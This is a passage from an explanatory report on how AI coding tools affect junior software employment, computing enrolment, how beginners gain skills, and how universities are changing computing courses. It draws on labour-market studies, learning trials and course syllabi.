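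Eckhardt and Goldschlag found much less movement out of computing. In the American Community Survey, the share of young computer science graduates working in computer and mathematical occupations was less than a percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. Their figures include people several years out of university, many of whom found their first job before ChatGPT was released. By contrast, the losses in the Census Bureau study are largest in the first months after graduation. The most exposed tenth of majors also includes subjects other than computing. Both results can be right, but the survey makes it unlikely that a large share of young computing graduates had left the field by 2024.

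### More graduates and different employers

Hollingsworth and Forster report that the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. Most 2024 graduates had started university around 2020, when technology companies were struggling to hire fast enough. Even if the number of entry-level jobs had stayed level after 2022, these graduates would have faced much more competition for them than earlier classes did.

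Universities told Hollingsworth and Forster that most of their graduates eventually find work, but that fewer go to large technology companies and more go to smaller businesses that want help with AI. One Tulane University student sent hundreds of applications with little response, then met an employee of a civil engineering firm that wanted someone to promote AI among its staff. A forestry company approached Georgia Tech for similar reasons. But a small firm with no software team may have nobody to teach a beginner.

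This shift is particularly hard on foreign graduates, who have enrolled in computing in large numbers. They generally need an H-1B work visa to stay in the United States, and an employer must sponsor it. Samir Khuller, who chairs Northwestern University's computer science department, told Hollingsworth and Forster that many of the smaller firms now hiring have little experience with these visas. The Trump administration is also seeking to raise the fee to more than $100,000. A large technology company might pay that for an exceptional recruit, but a small business probably would not pay it for a beginner.

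### Enrolment figures

Students reacted about three years after employers did. *You’re (not) Hired* dates the drop in hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds to the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science first fell visibly in autumn 2025, when it was 3.6% lower than a year earlier.

The decline then accelerated. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, which collects enrolment records from nearly all US colleges, found that computing enrolment in spring 2026 was down 8.4% from a year earlier at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year colleges. Its *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports autumn 2026 falls of 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment was almost unchanged, while enrolment in health subjects at four-year institutions grew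 by 6.2%.

Because enrolment covers students in every year of a degree, a modest fall in the total can mean a much larger fall in the number of new students. In a department with 100 students in each of four years, a 3.6% fall in the total means that the next class has only about 86 students. A further 12.4% fall a year later means that the class after that has about 52, unless some older students also switch to other subjects. In practice some do, so the number of new students has probably not halved nationally, but at some colleges it has. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of undergraduates in the subject grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later.

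Goldman Sachs economists quoted by Fortune (2026) attribute part of the delay to students needing time to see how recent graduates fare, and to the difficulty of reversing a choice made early in a degree. They think the current adjustment may be faster than usual because AI gets so much attention. Students generally respond to the job market. The Federal Reserve (2025) cites research by Conzelmann and colleagues showing that universities award more bachelor's degrees in a field when demand for workers in it rises.

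Visa policy has also reduced enrolment, mainly in graduate programmes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the number of international graduate students fell in autumn 2025, mostly in master's programmes, as federal policies limited or disrupted student visas. The number had risen by about 50% over several years before that. Eckhardt and Goldschlag put the fall in computing enrolment that autumn at 8% for undergraduates and graduate students combined, more than twice the fall for undergraduates alone. But visas are a poor explanation for the undergraduate fall, because the number of international undergraduates in all subjects rose by 3.2% over the same year, according to the National Student Clearinghouse.

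### Why many students still choose exposed subjects

In a Lumina Foundation and Gallup poll reported in Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% of students said they had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field because of AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite the same poll's finding that 16% of bachelor's degree students said they had already changed.

The poll had no question on whether students had moved towards or away from subjects exposed to AI. Some may have left computing because they feared for their job prospects, while others may have chosen an exposed subject to work with AI. The enrolment data show no general move away from exposed degrees. The most exposed fifth of degrees had 8% more students in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other exposed subjects more than made up for the fall in computer science. Most of that growth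 came before students had much reason to worry about AI, but enrolment in these degrees still rose slightly between 2024 and 2025.

Pay is an obvious reason to choose a degree that is highly exposed to AI, since graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the most. Students may also reasonably doubt that exposure means job losses. Engineering is highly exposed too, but an engineer who uses AI to draft a bridge still has to know whether the design is safe. Students seem to be avoiding computer science in particular, perhaps because they have seen AI write code and have heard about graduates who can't find work.

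### The cobweb model

Universities have gone through similar cycles before, including one in engineering that Richard Freeman described in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). In his model, students choose a subject based on current pay but graduate about four years later, by which time many others have made the same choice. A shortage therefore leads to a glut, and the glut to another shortage. Kuehn and Salzman say engineering is prone to such cycles because the degree's long, fixed curriculum delays supply and firms can't easily find a substitute for engineers' skills, so pay can rise sharply in the meantime.

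Suppose 100 engineers graduate each year and start on $80,000. Demand then jumps, as it did in the United States when the government set up NASA in 1958, and employers are now willing to pay $100,000 if there are only 100 graduates. Each additional graduate lowers starting pay by $1,000, and each additional $1,000 of pay attracts 0.8 more students, who graduate four years later. With N for the number of graduates and w for pay in thousands of dollars, the model is

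w(t) = 200 − N(t)

N(t + 4) = 100 + 0.8 × (w(t) − 80)

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 116 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 103 | $97,000 |
| 12 | 113 | $87,000 |
| 16 | 105 | $95,000 |
| Eventually | 109 | $91,000 |

Each swing is 80% as large as the last, so the market settles slowly. If students responded more strongly, with more than one extra student for each $1,000, the swings would grow instead.

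Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, challenged the assumption that students look only at current pay. In their model, students consider expected career earnings and how many others are likely to be in the profession when they graduate, so a large number of current students discourages new ones. If students in the example foresaw the glut, enrolment would move close to 109 straight away, and most of the cycle would disappear. Ryoo and Rosen found that engineering enrolment is very sensitive to career prospects, and that a model with some forward-looking behaviour fits the American data reasonably well. They concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they can forecast the market better than the people in it.

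Looking ahead helps students only if their forecasts are good. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses Ryoo and Rosen's model, notes that turning points are much harder to predict than long-term trends and often become visible in the data only years later. Computing enrolment kept growing for about two years after hiring turned, which fits Freeman's account, but students who were looking ahead could have behaved the same way, so the enrolment figures alone can't show how students reasoned. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect technology hiring to recover, and the first large fall in enrolment came in 2025, as coding agents were beginning to do whole tasks.

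### The class of 2030

Most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. Unless many others transfer into computing, the computing class of 2030 will be considerably smaller than those of the mid-2020s. The cobweb model would then predict a shortage of new graduates and rising pay. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains that skilled-worker visas have made these cycles milder since 1990, because employers can recruit from abroad within about a year instead of waiting four years for new graduates. Restrictions on foreign workers would therefore make the shortage worse.

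But the model assumes that demand changes once and then stays constant, and AI could keep changing it. Suppose 100 computing graduates a year now compete for 80 junior software jobs, and the class of 2030 has only 60 graduates. If there are still 80 jobs, employers will be 20 graduates short. If the number of jobs falls to 60, there will be one for each graduate. If AI halves it to 40, there will be 20 graduates too many, despite the smaller class. Unemployed graduates from earlier years would add to the surplus.

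Coding agents are improving so quickly that they could be far more capable in four years. Cheaper software might raise demand for developers enough to outweigh the effect of that improvement, as Bessen expects, but nobody can forecast the net effect for 2030 with much confidence.

AI also weakens the mechanism behind the cycle. Kuehn and Salzman attributed sharp rises in engineers' pay to the difficulty of replacing engineers' skills. A firm that can't find enough junior programmers in 2030 may give more of the work to AI agents. Pay would then rise little, and fewer students would return to computing. Falling enrolment could therefore cause a severe shortage of beginners, but that doesn't seem the most likely result.

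A shortage of experienced developers is more plausible, because firms that recruited few beginners between 2023 and 2026 will have few developers with four to seven years' experience in 2030, however many students enrol now. Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, warned in Hollingsworth and Forster's report that the industry will have no mid-career staff in a few years if hiring does not change. Whether firms will need experienced developers depends on how much senior work AI can also take over.

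## How beginners gain experience when AI does beginners' work

A company that will need experienced developers in 2030 could start training beginners now, but training costs money and a trained developer can leave. Beginners have usually made training worthwhile for employers by doing routine work for modest pay while learning from senior colleagues. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, beginners have less to offer in return for training.

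### Why firms stop training people they need

The economist Gary Becker argued that employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful to other employers, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that professional firms got around this by having trainees do billable work while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which paid for the associate's salary and training.

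Suppose that over two years a junior developer costs a firm $240,000 in pay and senior colleagues' time, and produces work worth $220,000. The net cost of training, C, is then $20,000. Once trained, the developer is worth $60,000 more to an employer than they cost; call this gain G. If the chance that the developer stays, q, is one half, the firm's expected gain is $30,000, which is more than the net cost of training, so it trains the developer.

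If AI reduces the value of the junior's work by $30,000, C rises to $50,000 and the firm stops training, even though some employer would still have gained $60,000. A single firm trains only if qG is greater than C, but firms as a group gain whenever G is greater than C. When C is between qG and G, here $30,000 and $60,000, each firm would like the others to do the training.

The junior could make the arrangement work by accepting a pay cut of slightly more than $20,000 over the two years, since the training will raise their later pay. But many graduates can't afford to, and few banks will lend them the money, because a bank can't repossess skills if the borrower defaults.

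### Garicano and Rayo's model

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, consider a trainee who has no money and works in exchange for training. AI does the simplest tasks at almost no cost, so the trainee is useful only after learning enough to outperform it. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and firms more to gain. In Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor, the skill a trainee needs to be useful, and a rising ceiling, the productivity of fully trained people.

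In the model, the profitability of training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI can then make training collapse.

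A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. It assumes that trainees earn nothing until training ends after T years, and that they can leave at any time with what they know.

1. A fully trained person produces Y a year. At a discount rate of r, that output is worth Y/r.
2. A trainee who can already produce x a year could leave and earn x. To keep the trainee, the senior must teach slowly enough that x never exceeds Y × e^(−r × years remaining).
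3. The trainee therefore starts at Y × e^(−rT), and their output grows at the rate r. Discounting cancels that growth, so the work is worth T × Y × e^(−rT) to the firm in today's money.
4. This is highest when T = 1/r, which means that the trainee starts at Y/e.

If AI's floor is below Y/e, the best plan does not change. If it is above Y/e, the trainee has to start at the floor, which leaves less to teach. The table assumes a discount rate of 20% and fully trained output of $200,000 a year.

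| Trained output ÷ floor | Trainee's starting output | Length of training | Value of trainee's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | $74,000 | 5.0 years | $368,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| 1.5 | $133,000 | 2.0 years | $270,000 |
| 1.25 | $160,000 | 1.1 years | $179,000 |

If the teaching costs $200,000, the firm stops training somewhere between the last two rows. A ratio below e doesn't always make training less profitable. If AI raises trained output to $300,000 and the floor is $150,000, the ratio is only 2, but the trainee's work is worth $520,000.

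The model fits law firms better than software companies, which pay beginners well from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little sign that young recruits in jobs exposed to AI had accepted lower starting pay, as they might in exchange for training. The model is most useful for showing that AI can threaten training even while it makes experts more valuable.

### Ide's model

A firm might also keep hiring beginners but give them worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Novices pick up tacit knowledge on the job, and in the basic version of the model they become exactly as skilled as the expert they worked with. Each expert can supervise only one project.

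In a simple example, there are eight novices and eight experts, and the experts' skills run from 1 to 8. If a project needs four novices, the two best experts employ all eight, who learn from them and reach an average skill of 7.5. If AI does half the novices' tasks, a project needs only two novices. The third- and fourth-best experts can then run projects too, so output rises and every novice still has a job. But the novices reach an average skill of only 6.5, which they pass on to the next generation.

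Novices would gladly pay to work for the best experts, but they can offer only their labour, which AI has just made less valuable. If AI also saves the experts enough time for each to run two projects, the problem disappears, and the top two would again teach all eight novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first outcome better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whom beginners now learn from.

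Computing graduates are already moving from large technology companies to smaller businesses, though it's unclear whether they learn less there. Experienced colleagues do seem to help. Ide notes that in Emanuel and colleagues' research on remote work, young engineers who had sat near experienced teammates later wrote better code and were more likely to leave for better jobs. A count of junior jobs wouldn't measure any loss of learning from colleagues.

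### Interviews in South Korea and Brazil

Several of the senior engineers whom Yu and Moon interviewed in March 2026 said they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors. A start-up founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". But an engineer at a large electronics company said juniors there still did much the same work, now with AI to help. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect beginners at large firms, but a single case can't establish that.

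Another senior's team deliberately gives newcomers work that AI could do in seconds. A newcomer might add a missing full stop, then take the change through review and release. Larger tasks follow, and eventually the newcomer has to find a problem and solve it without instructions.

The eight juniors were students or recent graduates, so they mainly described university. One got the same grade in two similar courses, but AI could do the assignments in one of them, and he felt that course had mostly taught him to use ChatGPT. He had tried to work without AI until he saw classmates getting nearly perfect marks with it.

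Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil with four months to about two years of experience. They generally used AI for work they could check, such as page layouts, simple database operations and tests. They avoided it for business rules and system design. One participant, however, let AI write a rule he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the change.

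In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors had largely stopped asking seniors how to write something and instead asked whether their solution suited the project. These are better questions, but seniors used to learn from the old ones what a junior didn't understand, so Bastos and Ribeiro recommend that mentors now question juniors about the basics. They also describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code, but juniors used to develop that judgment by writing the code they now hand to AI.

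Neither study can show that AI caused these changes. Both recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and had no comparison group, and both took place during a general slump in junior hiring. People may also misjudge their own habits. Nearly all of the Brazilian participants thought AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

### Trials of learning with AI

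Experiments can test more directly whether using AI affects learning by giving it to randomly chosen learners and later testing everyone without it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

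Those who had used AI averaged about 50%, compared with about 65% for the others. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person without AI outscored about 77% of those with it. The gap was largest in finding faults in code. AI didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half of the AI users also lost time by retyping the assistant's code by hand, and that without them the AI group was 25% faster.

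Over half the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the trial involved people learning something new, but few real beginners. They were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and took the quiz immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using an agent need to think less about what to ask.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested beginners by having first-year students in Sydney write three short programs in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Students with ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. Right after the session, 48% could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the web-search group. The gap in overall recall was about the same two days later, so the ChatGPT group had learned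 less rather than forgotten faster. They had also spent a third less time on the work, which may explain part of the difference. The trial didn't test whether students could then write a new program, which is harder than remembering one.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials in other subjects. Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practice mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people in total. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students studied with or without AI and took supervised tests.

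| Trial | Result while using AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear change in speed | 0.74 standard deviations lower |
| Bergh and Vassar | 89% against 69% on the programs | 39% against 52% on recall after two days (0.77 standard deviations lower) |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 48% better in practice | 17% lower in the exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | 127% better in practice | No detectable loss |
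| Liu and colleagues | Better | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Not comparable | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The gain Contractor and Reyes found is substantial, given that a study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation. Some of the gain remained a week later. AI users were more likely to break the test rules, but the estimated gain stays between 0.15 and 0.27 when the researchers exclude rule-breakers in various ways.

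Results in introductory programming are less negative overall than Bergh and Vassar's trial alone suggests. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier trial with beginners learning Python, which found no significant effect on retention immediately or a week later, and a study in which students with ChatGPT scored higher on computational thinking. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which AI improved students' exercise scores and reduced their frustration but did not improve their learning.

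Many of these studies are weak. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) rates much of the programming research it covers at high risk of bias. The trials are also short compared with the years it takes to become a senior developer. In the longest follow-up that Fan describes, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. There is good evidence that how well people do with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned, but it doesn't show that AI always harms learning.

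### Explanations, hints and finished code

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven people who asked AI only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. Four people who had AI write everything averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest.

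Other trials found similar differences. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had AI write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had AI. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But all these people chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able, and might have learned more anyway.

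Bastani and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning the two chatbots at random. Their hints version seems to have prevented the harm, but students who used it did much better in practice without doing clearly better in the exam. In Bassner and colleagues' experiment, students learned no more from a programming tutor that gave advice without revealing the solution than from a general chatbot. Hints can also be too demanding for a beginner. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those given direct advice had nearly three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those given only questions that prompted reflection. In a small experiment with 24 students, reported in *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen (2025) found weaker learning both among those who relied heavily on ChatGPT and among those who hardly used it.

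There is less evidence on whether students should try a problem before or after getting help. Yu and Moon cite research by Manu Kapur in which people who struggled with an unfamiliar problem before being taught understood it better than those who were taught first. This suggests trying first and asking AI afterwards. However, the highest scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, averaging 86%, came from two people who had AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the order may matter less than whether the learner thinks the problem through at some point.

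Practice records covering longer periods give similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied years of practice by competitive programmers, who solve coding puzzles against the clock. A shift towards AI-style practice was associated with slower improvement, but, as Fan notes, only among people who seemed to use AI as a substitute for their own work. The study infers AI use from patterns in the records and can't show that it caused the slower improvement.

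People who work faster get more chances to learn, which Goedecke offers as a reason for optimism. If a developer learns 75% as much from each task with AI, they need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. That could easily happen with a fast agent, provided the extra tasks teach something new. Someone who gives an agent 20 similar tasks without reading the results may learn almost nothing. Goedecke also suspects that nothing fully replaces working through the code by hand.

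### Is coding by hand the new assembly language?

Programmers once wrote a great deal of assembly language, a readable form of the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Today most write in languages such as C, and a program called a compiler translates their code into instructions they never look at. Writing C or Python may become just as unnecessary. If so, it would hardly matter that students who use AI remember less of their code.

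AI probably does make some skills less important. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. They tested whether people could read code, find its faults and understand the ideas behind it, because people need those skills to supervise AI. Their result is therefore hard to dismiss as the loss of an obsolete skill.

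The comparison with compilers is also imperfect. A C program has a largely fixed meaning, which the compiler is meant to preserve. An English instruction often leaves details open, such as which time zone applies to a discount, and somebody has to notice if the agent guesses wrong. Agents also still fail far more often than compilers. Their reliability is improving quickly, so this gap may shrink, but even a perfect agent couldn't know what a customer wants if nobody had decided.

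To check an agent's work, a reviewer needs to know what could go wrong more than how to write code. Suppose an agent builds a website that sells concert tickets. The site checks that a seat is free, takes the payment and then marks the seat as sold. It passes every test that involves one customer at a time. But if two people try to buy the last seat at the same moment, both may pay for it. A reviewer could ask the agent to test for this without writing any code, but only if they know it can happen. They also need to know what the business wants, which situations the tests leave out, and how to trace a fault when the agent's explanation is wrong.

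A good agent might well catch the ticket problem itself. As agents improve, the mistakes they leave will be harder to find, so beginners will have to learn more before they are useful as reviewers. Silicon Continent calls this level of skill the "supervision threshold", below which people compete with AI instead of directing it.

It isn't clear that beginners must write code by hand to gain experience. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned better because they had to fix mistakes themselves. Students might get similar practice by finding faults in an agent's code, but none of these trials compared learning to review code with learning to write it.

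Experts may need practice too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. In the procedures they did without AI, they found a type of growth that can become cancerous 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% after it. Yu and Moon note that the US aviation regulator has urged airlines to let pilots keep flying by hand so that they don't lose the skill.

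## What universities are changing in computing courses

Introductory computing courses have long had students write dozens of small programs that a coding agent can now produce in a minute or two each. Departments generally agree that graduates still need to understand code, but disagree about how much of it beginners should write themselves, when to introduce AI, and how to assess what students have learned.

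### What employers ask of new graduates

Job advertisements show that the tasks in junior posts are changing, but they give little information about where graduates fall short. To find out, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 24 people in ten countries who hire or assess software engineers, and 56 computing educators in 17 countries, about the same twelve skills.

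All respondents involved in hiring considered it very or extremely important for a beginner to evaluate AI's output critically. Most said the same of using AI tools responsibly and effectively (96%), learning independently (92%) and breaking a problem into parts (79%). When asked about recent graduates, 67% saw a significant gap in their ability to review code and 61% in their ability to debug it, while about a third saw one in their ability to write it.

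The ranking is rough because one person's answer moves a result by about four percentage points and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. The survey's list of twelve skills didn't include knowledge of a field such as medicine or finance, so the results can't show how much employers value that knowledge.

Educators had a higher opinion of their graduates than hirers did, and only 23% rated them weak at code review. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, since educators rated how proficient graduates were and hirers rated how large the gaps in their skills were. The two groups probably also had different graduates in mind.

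Employers had similar complaints before AI coding tools were common. Mahmoud and colleagues cite interviews from 2014 in which employers found new graduates weak at testing, communication and problem solving. A senior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* recalled that university teachers told students to test their work but never explained how. Others said that juniors submit too many changes for review at once. Skipping tests and submitting too much at once cause more trouble when an agent can write a large, untested change in minutes.

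Employers agree less about how much to value skill in directing AI. Half of the hirers strongly preferred candidates who could demonstrate it, while a third had no preference. Half allowed AI in technical interviews, and one had replaced whiteboard tests with pair programming to watch how candidates used their tools. A developer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said his company now judges applicants partly on the quality of their prompts. But when the researchers asked what separates good AI-assisted developers from poor ones, the most common answer was an understanding of fundamentals.

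### How soon should students use AI?

The University of Oregon keeps AI out of its first-year programming courses. Its computing department argues in *Preparing CS Majors for the AI Era* that students must fully absorb ideas such as variables and loops before they use AI to develop software. The trials of learning with AI give this some support, since people who had AI write their code tended to learn less.

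The main objection to banning AI is that a ban is hard to enforce. In Mahmoud and colleagues' survey, 95% of educators thought that many or almost all of their students used AI on assignments, and only 30% could usually detect AI-written code. An unenforceable ban on AI in homework penalises honest students unless the course also has supervised work.

Other departments introduce AI in the first course. Orit Hazzan, a computing education researcher at the Technion in Israel, argues in BLOG@CACM's *How GenAI Became a Disruptive Force in CS Higher Education* that universities should treat it as an essential tool for learning and teaching. Beginners can then build something interesting before they have mastered the details of a language, and they learn to use AI with a teacher's guidance. The risk is that students become dependent on AI. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student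 Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of students surveyed on a course that used GitHub Copilot from the first week said they relied on it too much.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), three computer scientists at Brown University, want to change the subject of the first course as well as its tools. In *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, they compare an agent to a "flaky compiler" because it turns a description into a running program, but unreliably. They conclude that beginners should learn early software engineering, which includes specifying what a program must do and taking responsibility for the result. Experienced developers spend much of their time on this, and it is close to what the hirers in the survey found lacking.

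The main objection is that a student who has never written a loop may not notice when one stops a step too early. Fisler and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal requires research into how to teach specification. Their approach is promising for students who can already program a little, but the evidence supports at least some practice without AI for complete beginners.

### Washington, Columbia and Oregon

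Magdalena Balazinska, who directs the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, told GeekWire in 2025 that "coding, or the translation of a precise design into software instructions, is dead". Balazinska argued that the hard part of software engineering is working out precisely what the computer should do. The school encouraged professors to experiment rather than imposing a new curriculum, and some let students use AI if they cited it as a collaborator, as they would a classmate.

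Allen School's *AI Education* lists two new courses. The school first piloted one, on AI-assisted software engineering, in autumn 2025 and plans to pilot the other, on AI coding tools, in autumn 2026. In the University of Washington's *CSE490A2*, a short course on AI-assisted development, students do a different professional task each week, such as reviewing code, debugging or sketching a user interface, on a program that the staff supply. Working on someone else's program is closer to a first job than writing one from scratch.

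*Adapting Computer Science Education to a Changing Tech Landscape* (Young, 2025) describes a working group of lecturers at Columbia University who are redesigning whole sequences of programming courses together. Students in the introductory courses use AI early to write, debug and test programs, while homework and exams put more weight on reading and understanding code. With AI's help, students can add a web page to a program that previously only printed text, or start using a specialist library for their field sooner.

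In COMS 3107, a Columbia elective in object-oriented programming, students judge whether AI-written code is correct, efficient and well designed, then use AI to improve existing code. Chris Murphy, who teaches at Columbia, says the emphasis is on using AI to improve code more than to write it.

Oregon introduces AI gradually. First-year students write code without it, and second-year courses introduce AI-assisted development. In CS322, a revised course, students begin without AI, then pair program with it by working together on the same code, and finally manage it as it writes whole programs. This order lets students compare the three ways of working and gives them some experience for judging the AI's output by the last stage.

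Oregon's later-year courses each use AI where it suits the subject. The graphics course held four-hour coding labs without AI in the first half of the autumn 2025 term, then assigned portfolio projects with AI, which students who objected to it could do without. The department has also run a ten-week capstone with projects from employers including Intel, and it planned a class in which students would work on an open-source C++ program of more than a million lines. Beginners rarely see a large existing system at university, although most who become developers will work on one.

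### The NUS–Google proposals

The National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google held a workshop for 30 academics and software practitioners in November 2025 and another for 60 students and recent graduates in January 2026. The resulting report, *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era*, appeared in June 2026 and covers the whole four-year degree.

For the first two years, it recommends keeping algorithms, data structures and the workings of computer systems, but spending less time on the syntax of a particular programming language. Students would also study ethics from the start and avoid specialising early in machine learning. It suggests a reverse-engineering exercise in which students work out the specification of a finished program. For example, they might experiment with a library-loans program, find that it blocks new loans after three overdue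 books, and ask whether the library intended that rule to cover children.

In the last two years, students would work on large systems, often with people from other fields, and learn to check AI-written code with increasing rigour:

- In code review and ordinary testing, people read the code and try particular cases.
- Static analysis uses software to look for likely faults without running the program.
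- Property-based testing checks a general rule against many generated inputs, for instance that a sorting program always returns the same items it received.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

The workshops' case for this training draws on a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. The projects produced code faster for a while, but they also had lasting increases in code complexity and in the number of potential problems found by automated checks. The report calls verification a durable advantage over AI. That seems optimistic because, as the report also notes, language models are already beginning to help write formal proofs.

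For departments that can't redesign a whole degree, the participants proposed "breadcrumbs", small exercises that lecturers add to existing courses and build on each year. An algorithms lecturer might ask students to find the case where an AI-written program fails, and a databases lecturer might ask whether a design exposes private records. These exercises need few resources, and individual lecturers can start straight away. However, the subject could end up scattered across courses, with none in which students direct an agent through a large project.

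Students and academics agreed on most of this, but students wanted more freedom to choose their projects and worried more about standing out to employers. The workshops were not a neutral sample of opinion, because the participants volunteered, about half of the students came from institutions in Singapore, and Google sells AI coding tools. According to the report, whether its proposals work is still an open question.

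### An introductory course, week by week

Vadaparty and colleagues' course shows how teaching with AI from the start works in practice. It ran for ten weeks at a large American research university, with more than 500 students:

| Week | Topics |
|---|---|
| 1 | Functions (reusable blocks of code) and working with Copilot |
| 2 | Variables, conditional statements, how a program uses memory |
| 3 | Loops, text, testing, using a debugger |
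| 4 | More loops, lists, files, breaking a problem into parts |
| 5 | Introduction to data science, dictionaries (lists that look up a value by its label) |
| 6 | More on breaking problems into parts and testing |
| 7 | Images and image filters |
| 8 | Copying images, introduction to games and randomness |
| 9 | A large example game |
| 10 | Using ready-made Python modules to automate tedious tasks |

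Most of these topics would appear in any introductory course, but this one puts more emphasis on testing, which comes in weeks 3 and 6, and on dividing a problem into functions small enough for Copilot to write and for students to check. In lectures, instructors showed incorrect Copilot answers and asked students to find the mistakes. Students also built three open-ended projects larger than the usual beginners' exercises.

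Even so, exams counted for 55% of the grade and projects for only 10%, and students took most of the exams without Copilot. In the final exam, 70% of the marks were for short questions on skills such as tracing, testing and debugging code, 15% for writing code without Copilot and 15% for writing a larger program with it. Some students thought it unfair to learn with Copilot and then lose it in exams. The instructors wanted students to be able to work with and without it, but the complaint suggests they needed to explain the reason for this.

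### A course on directing agents

Students who can already program can start with more ambitious work. University of Texas at Austin's *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) is a course for students who have studied computer systems. They learn to decide which parts of a problem to specify, which to delegate to an agent and which to verify, through four main assignments:

1. They build a search engine for email. Once it works, the instructor changes the specification, and it must also survive crashes and handle searches while the messages are changing.
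2. They write a program that ranks other programs by running time with a limited computing budget. Each student or pair then proposes a change to a classmate's code and reviews the change that somebody else proposes to theirs.
3. They build a fast index that several users can search at once, compare two designs, and use the results to choose a final one.
4. They extract tables from PDF files, first from controlled examples and then from real scientific papers.

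The mid-assignment changes imitate real software work, where a design that passes its current tests may be hard to adapt later. The university supplies the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, but the instructor acknowledges that students who pay for larger subscriptions have an advantage. The University of Michigan's *Course Syllabus* (2026) describes another advanced course, which starts with AI coding tools and ends with students building their own orchestrator, a program that coordinates several agents.

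### Testing students when an agent can do the homework

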